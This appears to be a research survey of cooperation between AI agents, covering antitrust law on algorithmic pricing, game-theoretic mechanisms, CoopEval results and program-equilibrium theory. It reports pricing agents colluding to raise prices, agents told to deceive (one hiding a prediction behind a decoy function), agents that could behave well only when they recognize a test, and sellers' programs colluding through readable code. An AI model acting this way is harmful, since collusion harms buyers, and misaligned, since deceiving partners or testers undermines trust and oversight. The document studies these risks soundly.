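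A year earlier, another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, had rejected a claim about the same company's software in Las Vegas. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels* attributes the different results mainly to whether the guests had plausibly alleged that the software mixed rivals' private data. Neither court decided whether any hotel had colluded.

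The US Justice Department is applying the same long-standing rules to new software. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in September an official told companies to know what data go into their pricing tools, where the results go, and whether the tools pool private information from competitors. The official also said that a criminal case requires proof of an agreement beyond reasonable doubt.

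Under these federal rules, sellers whose agents behaved like those with the full record would probably not be liable, since the agents saw only posted prices and exchanged no messages. Anthropic's agents with a private channel look much more like an ordinary cartel, but a court would still have to decide whether messages between agents amount to an agreement between firms that never asked for one. Telling an agent to act independently is not enough to keep prices low, as Bichler and colleagues found when they gave their agents that instruction.

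European Union law reaches somewhat further because Article 101 of the EU's main competition rules covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. Firms can therefore break the law by knowingly coordinating, even if they never agree on terms. In *Eturas*, a case about travel agencies that shared a booking system, the EU's top court accepted that firms can collude through shared software without an explicit agreement. According to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*, firms could avoid liability by publicly distancing themselves from the coordination or reporting it to the authorities.

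But even in the EU, firms may watch their rivals' prices and respond to them. Lexgo's *Agentic AI the next antitrust frontier* notes that purely parallel pricing is not itself unlawful but is hard to distinguish from illegal signalling. An agent that raises its price because it expects its rival to follow is close to the boundary between the two.

EU enforcers are looking for cases. One official told a conference in Washington that a large-scale check of pricing algorithms had found possible red flags, MLex reports. According to MLex's *AI agents need close antitrust attention, EU's chief competition economist says*, the European Commission's chief competition economist has also called for "serious reflections" on agents that collude on their own initiative. In France, companies and institutions warned the competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, that collusion could become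 a problem if shopping agents start negotiating prices. The authority's July 2026 opinion, *AI agents*, recommends making full use of existing rules before adding new ones.

So neither system has a general rule against high prices that agents reach independently. Such a rule would be hard to write, because a seller that matches its rival's price may only be responding to what it observes.

### Counting everyone affected

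Whether cooperation does good is a separate question from whether it is legal. We can answer it by comparing what happens when the agents cooperate with what would have happened otherwise, counting the gains and losses of everyone affected, including people without an agent.

| Cooperation | Change for the cooperating parties | Change for outsiders | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord and tenant trade an early move-in for a longer lease | +$400 | none | +$400 |
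| Both charger sellers charge $18 instead of $15, with 20 buyers who would pay only $16 | +$140 | −$260 | −$120 |
| Pricing agents with the full record, compared with competition | +22.8 | −37.8 | −15.0 |

The last row uses Bichler and colleagues' market with different products. All three examples would count as successes in a study that measured only how well the agents did for their own firms.

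Asking where the cooperating parties' gain comes from is more useful than looking only at the total or forbidding any loss to outsiders. When all 100 buyers still buy chargers at $18, the total doesn't change, but most people would object because the sellers gain only what the buyers lose. A rule that no outsider may ever lose would be too strict, because it would stop a landlord and a tenant from signing a lease whenever somebody else wanted the flat. The landlord and tenant gain because they found better terms, and they would gain just as much if nobody else had wanted the flat.

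The count of gains and losses to outsiders also has to cover a long enough period. If fishermen agree to limit their catch, people who buy fish pay more this year. But if the fish would otherwise disappear, the limit may leave those buyers better off over ten years. Fishermen who only wanted a higher price could make the same argument, so it needs evidence that the fish would disappear without the limit.

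An agent will rarely know enough to do this calculation, but it can usually tell whether it is dealing with a competitor or a customer, which is a good first indication of whether cooperating would harm outsiders. US courts similarly treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal without weighing its effects, but for most other restraints they compare the harm to competition with the benefits. The same caution applies to anything that helps agents cooperate, because binding promises, or code that agents can read, would work as well for two sellers who want to charge $18 as for a landlord and a tenant.

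## Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Two loyal agents in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, but a change in their situation can make cooperation the best choice for each user, even if neither agent cares about the other side. The agents may expect to meet again, or have records that strangers can read. They may also hand their decisions to a mediator, or sign a contract that penalizes defection.

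As before, each principal gets 2 if both agents cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one agent defects, its principal gets 3 and the other principal gets 0.

### Repetition

Suppose the same two agents play repeatedly, and after each round there is a probability *p* of another. Both cooperate until one defects, and from then on both defect in every round.

Defecting gains an agent's principal 1 in the current round (3 instead of 2) but costs 1 in each later round (1 instead of 2). The expected number of later rounds is

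*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p*/(1 − *p*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the agents can expect at least one more round on average, which requires *p* to be at least 1/2. If *p* is 0.8, they can expect four more rounds. An agent that keeps cooperating then gets its principal an average total of 10, compared with 7 for an agent that defects at once.

A milder punishment can work too. An agent playing tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other agent's previous move. An agent that defects once against it and then goes back to cooperating gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, if there is one, because it gets 0 instead of 2. Defecting this way has no expected gain if 2*p* is at least 1, so the threshold is again 1/2.

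The agents must not know when the game will end. If they do, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the last round. Since both will defect then anyway, neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

Repetition also works less well in large groups, where an agent can punish one defector only by withdrawing its cooperation from everybody. Selfish instructions took over in simulated groups of 64 even though the agents in each group played 20 rounds together.

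### Reputation

Two agents that will never meet again can still have a reason to cooperate if their future partners will see what they did. Suppose every new partner reads an agent's record and defects if the agent has ever cheated. The calculation is then the same as for repetition, except that *p* is the chance of another deal with anyone.

In practice, some partners won't check. If a share *q* of them do, a cheat gets 1 from those and 3 from the rest, or 3 − 2*q* on average in each later deal, while an honest agent gets 2. The cheat also gains 1 in the first deal. Honesty is at least as good if

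1 + (1 − 2*q*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ 0

which simplifies to *pq* ≥ 1/2. If the chance of another deal is 0.8, at least five partners in eight must check.

A plain record of an agent's choices can also mislead. An agent that defects against a known cheat is helping to enforce the system, but the record makes it look like a cheat itself. One solution is a rule that an agent loses its good standing only by defecting against a partner in good standing. To apply that rule, anyone reading the record needs to know the standing of the agent's past partners, which depends on how they treated their own partners, and so on.

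### Mediators

In game theory, a mediator chooses for any player that delegates to it, following a plan made public in advance. It solves the Prisoner's Dilemma if its plan is to cooperate for both agents when both delegate, and to defect for the one that delegates when only one does.

| | Second agent delegates | Second agent defects on its own |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent delegates** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
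| **First agent defects on its own** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Delegating to the mediator is better than defecting if the other agent delegates, and equally good if the other agent defects. The two are also equally good if the other agent cooperates without delegating, because the mediator then defects and the delegator's principal gets 3. A loyal agent therefore loses nothing by delegating instead of defecting.

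An escrow service works similarly. It holds the buyer's money and the seller's web domain, and exchanges them once it has both. If only one side delivers, the service returns what that side handed over.

### Contracts

Suppose the agents sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other side 1.5. If only one defects, its principal gets 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and the other principal gets 0 + 1.5 = 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel out.

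| | Second agent cooperates | Second agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
| **First agent defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the other agent does, so both cooperate and nobody pays. Any payment above 1 would work, because a defector gains 1. If the other side discovers only half of defections, the payment must be more than 2.

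Some weaker arrangements do not help. Letting the agents talk, or having a platform recommend a choice to each of them, leaves the payoffs unchanged. If only one agent commits to cooperating, the other still gets 3 by defecting.

### Why everyone may still defect

Tewolde and colleagues prove that in any game where every player prefers some other outcome to an equilibrium, mediators and contracts can each make the preferred outcome an equilibrium too. Repetition and a sufficiently detailed reputation system can also do this if another round is likely enough.

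The proof does not rule out universal defection, which remains an equilibrium under all four mechanisms. If the other agent will defect in every round whatever happens, the best reply is to defect in every round too. The same is true if every stranger ignores good records. Delegating to a mediator gains nothing if the other agent won't delegate, and signing a contract has no effect if the other agent won't sign.

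Some of these mechanisms make it easier to escape mutual defection than others. Under repetition, an agent that tries to start cooperating with a defector gets 0 instead of 1 in that round. An agent that offers to delegate to a mediator or sign a contract loses nothing if the other side refuses, so a loyal agent can make the offer even when it expects a refusal.

### What CoopEval found

*CoopEval*, which Tewolde and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, compares the four mechanisms in practice. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and a small Qwen model. Their instructions were to maximize their own points. Every combination of models played four games:

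- the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above
- the three-player public goods game, in which each player keeps 1 unit or puts it into a common pot
- a Traveller's Dilemma with claims from 2 to 5
- a trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest another $4 with a partner who already holds $1 of the investor's money. The partner's business quadruples the money, and the partner decides whether to share the proceeds equally.

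Under repetition and reputation, the models knew there was an 80% chance of another round, and they saw the last three rounds. In the reputation set-ups, partners changed every round. In one version, models saw only their partner's own recent games, and in another they also saw the earlier games of that partner's past partners. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a design, and the players voted on which to use. Each player then decided whether to delegate to the mediator or sign the contract. A contract took effect only if everyone signed.

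The table gives the average payoff on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows the results when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common.

| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After better-scoring models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
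| Reputation, longer record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not tested |
| Reputation, shorter record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not tested |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediators | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, the five recent models almost always defected. Only GPT-4o, from May 2024, cooperated about half the time, and it did so less often in the public goods game.

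Contracts have the highest average mainly because of the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, repetition, mediators and contracts did about equally well, and in the trust game repetition did best. The ranking of these three mechanisms is therefore less firm than it appears from the averages.

The last column is encouraging because, with repetition, mediators or contracts, the models that cooperated well earned more and spread. Without a mechanism, the spread of successful models destroyed cooperation. GPT-4o died out and the average fell from 0.07 to 0.02. Under the mechanisms, the models most often cited their own payoff and the game's equilibrium as reasons for their choices, so they mostly cooperated out of loyalty to their own side.

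Some users can still lose when the average is high. Contracts let players transfer points, and under them Claude averaged only 0.85 points in the public goods game, less than the 1 point it would have had if nobody had contributed. Qwen averaged 1.78. The figure for Claude is very uncertain, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which a user would reasonably call disloyal.

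### Why the mechanisms differed in practice

All the mechanisms can support full cooperation in theory, but the models had to work out how. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the mechanisms differ in how easily an agent can see what to do. A good contract makes cooperating the better choice in every case, so an agent only has to compare a few numbers. With a mediator, the agent has to decide whether to delegate. With reputation, it has to interpret a stranger's history, predict what the stranger will do, and guess how later partners will judge its own response.

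Voting also helped mediators and contracts, because the whole group needed only one good proposal. In most games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70% to 90% of the time. The models were especially good at writing contracts for the public goods game, where 94% of their proposals made contributing at least as good as holding back, whatever the others did.

The gap between mediators and contracts came largely from the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen, which often failed to delegate to a mediator that would have helped them. GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating as its best choice but then chose partly at random to stay unpredictable. It averaged 0.24 with mediators, while the other models apart from Qwen averaged 0.76 to 0.87. Current models would probably make this mistake less often.

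Reputation failed, and better arithmetic alone might not fix it. Apart from the two Gemini versions, the models defected 50% to 100% of the time in the first round of the public goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma, which gave them bad records from the start. When a partner had just defected, they defected at least 80% of the time. They were also less cooperative towards a partner that had just cooperated than towards one with no history, so cooperating brought little benefit. Tewolde acknowledges that the set-up gave agents no way to agree on how to interpret a record, such as the rule about good standing, and that a different design might do better.

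The longer record led to less cooperation than the shorter one. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in *The Memory Curse*, where the same agents met repeatedly. Seven open-weight models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the agents saw more of their history. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma when it could see two past rounds, but 21% when it could see 80.

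The drop in cooperation came mostly from what the history contained. When Liu and colleagues replaced the history with an invented record of cooperation of the same length, the agents cooperated much more. An early defection stays visible for longer in a longer history, and the agents keep reacting to it. Training one small model on examples of reasoning about the future largely fixed the problem, even in games it had not trained on. The other ten combinations of model and game cooperated at least 95% of the time however much history the agents saw, so this is a weakness of particular models in particular games and may fade as models improve.

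### Markets and contracts with more moving parts

The games in *CoopEval* have only a few possible moves, and everyone can see what each player did. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) tests similar mechanisms in a simulated market. Eighteen agents each made one of three goods and needed the other two, so they had to barter. An agent could accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing. The market ran for 200 rounds, and Ng and Shen gradually added 16 programs that always cheated. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned.

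| Mechanism | Points |
|---|---|
| Mediator that carries out trades | 1,556 |
| Agents can drop and choose trading partners | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| No added mechanism | 1,209 |
| Contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Public reputation scores | 1,105 |
| Court that hears complaints for a fee | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 685 |

Mediation did best here, but contracts, which had the highest average in *CoopEval*, did slightly worse than adding no mechanism. This is partly because the market already had what *CoopEval* counts as a mechanism: the agents met the same neighbours repeatedly and remembered who had cheated them. That gave them a reason to be honest even without contracts, so contracts had less to add.

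Contracts also hindered trade. An agent had to propose one, wait for the other side to review and sign it, and then deliver, whereas using the mediator took one extra step and cost nothing. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 without. They also broke 21% of the contracts that came due, despite the penalty.

Ng and Shen ran each version only once, with one older model, DeepSeek-V3, so the differences between contracts, reputation scores and no added mechanism could easily be chance. The poor results for the court and for private punishment are harder to dismiss, and they fit a familiar problem in which everyone benefits when somebody punishes a cheat, but each agent would rather someone else did it. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes related experiments in which reasoning models often avoided joining a group that could punish free-riders.

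How agents write a contract matters too. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents cross a board of coloured squares, using up a chip of the matching colour for each step. Each agent had plenty of one colour and needed some of the other agent's. They could promise to use their own chips for each other's later steps, but without a contract they broke 32% of those promises.

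Some pairs of agents could first negotiate a contract that listed the squares each would pay for, and a program enforced it. Others had a contract in ordinary language, and another model decided at each move whether the contract applied. On boards where each agent needed the other's help, both finished 61% of the time with no contract, 79% with a contract in code, and only 46% with one in ordinary language. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, usually too few to finish. Agents with an ordinary-language contract seemed to rely on it too much and arranged fewer of the extra trades they still needed.

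On other boards, one agent could finish alone and the other could not. The contracts written in code raised the weaker agent's score by 68% but made no significant difference to the stronger agent's. A loyal agent for the stronger side would have little reason to sign unless it got something in return. Wyse and colleagues suspect the models missed better routes that a contract could have opened for the stronger agent.

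Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* that when a contract cannot distinguish all the future situations that matter, some loss remains that no common mechanism can remove. They propose agents that give some weight to other people's welfare, which could reduce the loss, but such agents would no longer be loyal in the strict sense.

### What each mechanism needs in a real market

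Repetition takes the least setup. Each agent must recognize the other when they meet again, find out what it did last time, and expect enough future business to make cooperation worthwhile. All three conditions hold between a manufacturer and its regular supplier, but usually none do when a person sells a keyboard to a stranger.

Reputation can support cooperation between agents that have never met, but only if an agent cannot easily escape its record. Wyse and colleagues point out that people can start and shut down AI agents at will. A firm could replace an agent that had cheated with a new one, and the models in *CoopEval* treated newcomers better than partners that had just cooperated. One solution is to attach the record to the user or firm that the agent represents, which is harder to replace.

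The record must also be accurate. In a second experiment, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats in the mediated market with agents that spread rumours. The most effective rumours cited a real trade and added an accusation nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. Together with bait offers, the rumours reduced honest agents' earnings by 13%.

A mediator needs control over what both sides do. An escrow service has that control over a payment, but not over the quality of a year's consulting work. A mediator must also be neutral. *Guardrails Between Agents* points out that when three rival coding agents in an Anthropic experiment settled their conflict with a contest, the winner had chosen measures that favoured itself. Finally, a mediator must be cheap. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, cooperation is worth 1 to each principal, so neither would use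 a mediator that charged each of them more than that. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) observes that studies often ignore such costs.

A contract needs someone to enforce it and money or something else of value to transfer. Madmon and Tennenholtz note that a platform that already charges for its services could handle such payments, while a decentralized network often has nobody who could make a participant pay. A contract also needs proof of what each side did. It is easy to prove that goods were delivered by Friday, but hard to prove that an agent was candid. If a tenant's agent hides her wish to move in early, the landlord may never find out, so no penalty would follow.

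That problem affects the other mechanisms too. If nobody detects an agent's cheating, its partner won't punish it and its reputation won't suffer. A mediator could wait until it had both agents' information before sharing any of it, but it could not tell whether either agent had left something out. All four mechanisms therefore work better for promises about visible actions, such as payment and delivery, than for promises to share private information. Yet negotiators often miss good trades because they keep information secret.

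### Whether simple games tell us much about real agents

Some researchers doubt that experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma can tell us much about deployed agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, by Cecilia Tilli, gives four reasons:

- The games are too simple for the results to carry over to complicated situations.
- Language models react strongly to how a game is described, and they have probably read about the famous ones in training.
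- Models may not be strategic enough for their choices to mean much. An agent that cooperates because it has misunderstood its own interests may defect once it understands them.
- Models may recognize that they are in a test and behave differently.

The point about simplicity is hard to rebut, because contracts ranked first in *CoopEval* but did worse than the baseline in Ng and Shen's market. The concern about familiar games also has some support. Tewolde and colleagues never named the games and gave the moves neutral labels, but Gemini still wrote, "This is a classic Prisoner's Dilemma." The models did best in that game, and the researchers suspect that its frequency in training data may be one reason.

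Strategic competence is less of a worry now that models have improved. Recent models in *CoopEval* defected almost every time when defecting scored higher, and mostly cooperated when a contract made cooperating score higher. Confused agents would not change their behaviour so consistently. It is harder to say how much the models' awareness of being in a test affected the results, since a game with numbered moves and points looks nothing like a real purchase.

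The Cooperative AI Foundation proposes studying the properties of individual agents instead of simulating whole dilemmas. Researchers would ask how a property affects the outcome when agents interact, then measure how strongly a particular agent has it. The proposed properties include whether an agent keeps commitments even when doing so leaves it worse off, looks for Pareto improvements, judges accurately whom to trust, and resists exploitation. Researchers can test a single property in many different tasks, which makes the results depend less on how one task is described and makes the tests harder for the model to recognize.

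This would help most with repetition and reputation, which depend on how agents judge one another and respond to a defection. It matters less for a contract that makes cooperation the best choice whatever the other side does, since an agent then needs only to understand the terms and follow its user's interests. The Foundation acknowledges that researchers using this approach might define a property badly or leave out an important one.

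Simulations would still be useful for checking predictions. Researchers could measure how often an agent keeps a promise in ordinary tasks when it would do better to break it, predict from this how the agent will treat its regular trading partners, and then run a simulated market to test the prediction. A prediction that proved correct in several different markets would be much better evidence about deployed agents than another score in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

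## Readable agents and agreements that leave no party worse off

A contract needs someone to enforce it, and a mediator needs the trust of both sides. Software agents can sometimes cooperate without a contract or a mediator. A human negotiator can only promise to cooperate, but a program's owner can show the other side the rules it will follow.

### A program that cooperates with its own copy

Suppose each principal in a one-off Prisoner's Dilemma submits a program, and each program receives the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs in which neither principal could gain by replacing their own. In one such equilibrium, both principals submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects.

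If both principals submit this program, the codes match, both programs cooperate, and each principal gets 2. If one principal submits a different program, the codes don't match, so the other program defects and the principal who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, even though they play only once and sign no contract. The program is also safe to use against one that always defects, because it defects too and gets 1, as any defector would.

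Unlike in the ordinary game, a principal who changes her program here also changes what the other program does.

The rule is fragile because it compares text rather than behaviour. A program with one renamed variable would fail the test even if it did the same thing, and two firms that wrote their agents separately would almost never produce matching programs. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

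### Proofs and simulations

A sturdier program checks what the other program will do, regardless of how the other program is written. It searches for a mathematical proof, up to a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, it never cooperates with a program that defects, so nobody can exploit it.

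Two copies of this agent cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Roughly, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. If there were a short enough proof that both copies cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both copies cooperate. The copies find that proof and cooperate. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022 that this still works when the proof search has a length limit, if the limit is large enough.

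Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out many such results on paper and in a proof checker rather than by running the programs' proof searches, which would be computationally impractical. Some of the results are surprising. Two copies of a program that cooperates unless it can prove the other will defect will defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous, because the same circular reasoning now lets each copy prove that the other will defect. Against the stricter program, this program cooperates while the stricter one defects.

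Another approach is for each program to simulate the other and copy its choice. If both do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that the program should cooperate outright with a small probability, say 5%, and simulate the other program the rest of the time. Each simulation has a 5% chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 steps on average. When two copies of this program meet, the last step always cooperates and every earlier step copies it, so both programs cooperate. A program that always defects gets an average of 1.10 against this one (3 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise), so its principal would do better with a program that cooperates and gets 2.

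In practice, programmers found it hard to make use of an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

### Language models that write and read programs

Language models may be better at this than the programs in that tournament, because they can interpret code that wasn't written for them to read. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested 12 models on whether they could predict if each of 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the names in the code were meaningless. Current models are much stronger programmers and would presumably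 do better.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents running on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. Each contest had ten stages. At each stage, the agents could study their opponent's program from the previous stage before writing new ones to play the game. The programs could also read each other's current code as they played. Some agents had instructions simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to mislead the opponent where it helped.

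All three types scored highest against cooperative opponents, and the other two types exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, though some tried hard to. In a game about collecting coins on a grid, one deceptive agent planned to predict its opponent's next move from the opponent's published code and to hide the prediction behind a decoy function and a misleading comment. Its program made the prediction but left out the decoy.

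These agents used readable code differently from how the theory assumes. Their programs examined the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. Instead, the agents read their opponents' previous code between stages and adapted to it. This helps an agent predict its opponent but commits neither side to anything, because both can submit a new program at the next stage. Since the agents met repeatedly, they might have cooperated even without seeing any code.

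Cooperation did not always survive competition, either. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types became more common, agents that only maximized their score took over in the coin game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

In a separate test, they asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, to write programs that cooperate with similar rather than identical code. The model wrote ten pairs of programs, each program without seeing the other in its pair, and the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. They may not have solved the problem of renamed variables, because the instructions also suggested that a program could start by cooperating and fall back on tit-for-tat, which would produce much the same behaviour without reading any code.

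### Strategies in ordinary language

Most users will instruct their agents in words, not code. Glass tested strategies written as short public documents and interpreted by a language model. In each round, one player held 60 units and either shared them equally or took them all, and the choice could depend on the other player's document. Claude Opus 4.6 read both documents and made the choice. Nine strategies played every possible pairing in both roles.

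A strategy of treating others as they would treat it scored highest (59.1). Always sharing came eighth (48.1) and always taking came last (40.4). The payoffs favoured sharing because Glass assumed that each extra unit matters less than the one before. A player therefore gained only a fifth as much by taking everything as it lost when another player refused to share with it. The ranking might not hold in a sale where every dollar counts equally.

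Two of the top three strategies did not share with each other, although both were cooperative. One punished players whose generosity rewarded selfish ones, while the other punished anyone who took from generous players, in order to protect them. Two users with reasonable ideas of fairness could likewise write instructions that clash, even if each user's agent would cooperate with a copy of itself.

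The judge also had to settle questions that the documents left open. For example, if each player promises to treat the other as the other would treat them, the promises are kept whether both share or both take. Claude chose sharing, on the grounds that such a strategy is cooperative in spirit. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, agreed with Claude's decisions in 79 and 78 of the 81 cases, so the result depends little on which of these three models is the judge. All the disagreements concerned borderline questions, such as whether a strategy counts as too generous.

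### When the other side cannot trust what it reads

In Glass's tournament, the judge carried out whatever each document said, so nobody could publish one strategy and follow another. Nothing guarantees this for real agents. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, letting them read each other's programs leaves the possible equilibrium results the same as in the original game. A firm would be in this position if it published friendly instructions but ran its agent on different ones, or if its agent behaved well in tests but could tell when it was being tested.

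Someone therefore has to verify that the published agent is the one doing the negotiating. Users also wouldn't want to publish all of their agent's instructions, which usually include secrets such as the highest price it may pay. A practical system would probably have to show the other side the agent's rules for cooperating, hide the user's limits, and let both sides check that the hidden instructions don't override the rules.

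### Readable code and collusion

The two charger sellers could use the same rule to collude. Each could submit a program that charges $18 if the other's code is identical and $15 otherwise. A seller who switched to another program would face a rival charging $15 and could earn no more than $250, compared with $400 if both charge $18. The programs would keep the price at $18 even in a single round, without messages or the threat of a later price war.

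Sellers might not need to see each other's full code. Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs that had only partial information about their opponents. They measured transparency from 0, where a program has no information about its opponent, to 1, where it can identify its opponent exactly. In one set of simulations, a program cooperated only if it calculated at least an 80% chance that its opponent was one it was programmed to cooperate with. When transparency was 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it.

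Less cautious programs needed much less information. When 50% confidence was enough, full cooperation became possible at 0.14 or 0.07, depending on the kind of information the programs received. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These thresholds come from eight toy programs, so they are weak evidence of where the threshold would lie for language models. But they suggest that hiding part of an agent's code from a rival may not prevent collusion. A regulator might want customers and inspectors, but not competitors, to be able to read agents, which would be hard to arrange if the code were public.

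### Disagreeing about what happens without a deal

Even when both sides can make binding promises, they may not agree on what to promise. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both know that they will defect without a deal, so both can see that mutual cooperation is better. The result without a deal is much less clear in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash.

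The bike's owner and buyer are in this position when each can give their agent a rigid price limit. Suppose each is confident that the other will give way, and so expects to gain $20. The surplus is only $30, so no agreed split can give both of them the $20 they expect without one. Each could also be exaggerating their confidence to get a better split, and the other can't tell.

In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way round this problem called a safe Pareto improvement. It is a change to the game that leaves every player at least as well off as they would have been, however they would have played the original. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two parties about to fight over a territory. They could instead hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of getting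 the territory as a war would, without the losses from fighting.

### A worked example

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) shows how this can work in a version of Chicken where the two sides don't have to agree on any odds. The second player has an extra option to concede, which is worth a lot to the first player.

| | Second player dares | Second player swerves | Second player concedes |
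|---|---|---|---|
| **First player dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **First player swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Each cell lists the first player's payoff first. The second player would never choose to concede, because swerving is better for him whatever the first player does. Without an agreement, the game is therefore ordinary Chicken. But conceding produces the highest total payoff, 8, and an agreement can use it.

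Under the agreement, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and they reveal their choices at the same time. They promise in advance what they will do after the reveal and what the first player will pay the second.

| What the players write | Payoffs without the agreement | Payoffs with the agreement | What the players do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "dare" | −9, −9 | −2, −2 on average | Hold a lottery: both dare with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve |
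| First "dare", second "swerve" | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 3 |
| First "swerve", second "dare" | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 |
| Both write "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Second concedes, first pays 4 |

Every original payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 becomes −2, 1 becomes 3, 3 becomes 4, and 5 stays at 5. No payoff in ordinary Chicken is higher than 5, so neither player is worse off in any of the four cases.

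Suppose each player thinks that if they dare, there is a 95% chance the other will swerve and a 5% chance of a crash. Each then expects 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 9 = 4.3 from daring. These add up to 8.6, more than the 8 available, so no fixed split would satisfy both. Under the agreement, each expects 4.65. Both can accept it even though their forecasts contradict each other, because each compares the two columns of payoffs row by row. Neither has to reveal a forecast, so neither can gain by exaggerating one.

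### Why the agreement keeps the crash costly

If the players promised to do something harmless whenever both write "dare", daring would be less risky, and they would do it more often. This is why they agree on a lottery that can still end in a crash.

In ordinary Chicken, a player who thinks the other will dare with probability *p* gets 5 − 14*p* on average by daring and 3 − 2*p* by swerving, so daring is better only if *p* is below 1/6. Under the agreement, the averages are 5 − 7*p* and 4 − *p*, and the threshold is still 1/6. The agreement halves every difference between payoffs, so it gives neither player a new reason to dare or to swerve.

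If the players changed only the crash payoff, from −9 to −2, daring would be worthwhile whenever the other player's probability of daring was below 2/5. In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each would dare 2/5 of the time instead of 1/6. Both would dare in 16% of games, up from about 3%, and each player's average payoff would fall from 2.67 to 2.2, even though the crash itself would be less harmful.

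A similar problem could affect AI agents that agree on a fallback in advance. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe two AI assistants choosing one of three time slots for a meeting. The first principal gets 3 from the first slot and the second principal gets 1, while the second slot reverses these payoffs. The third slot gives each principal 1. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. This could happen if each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite.

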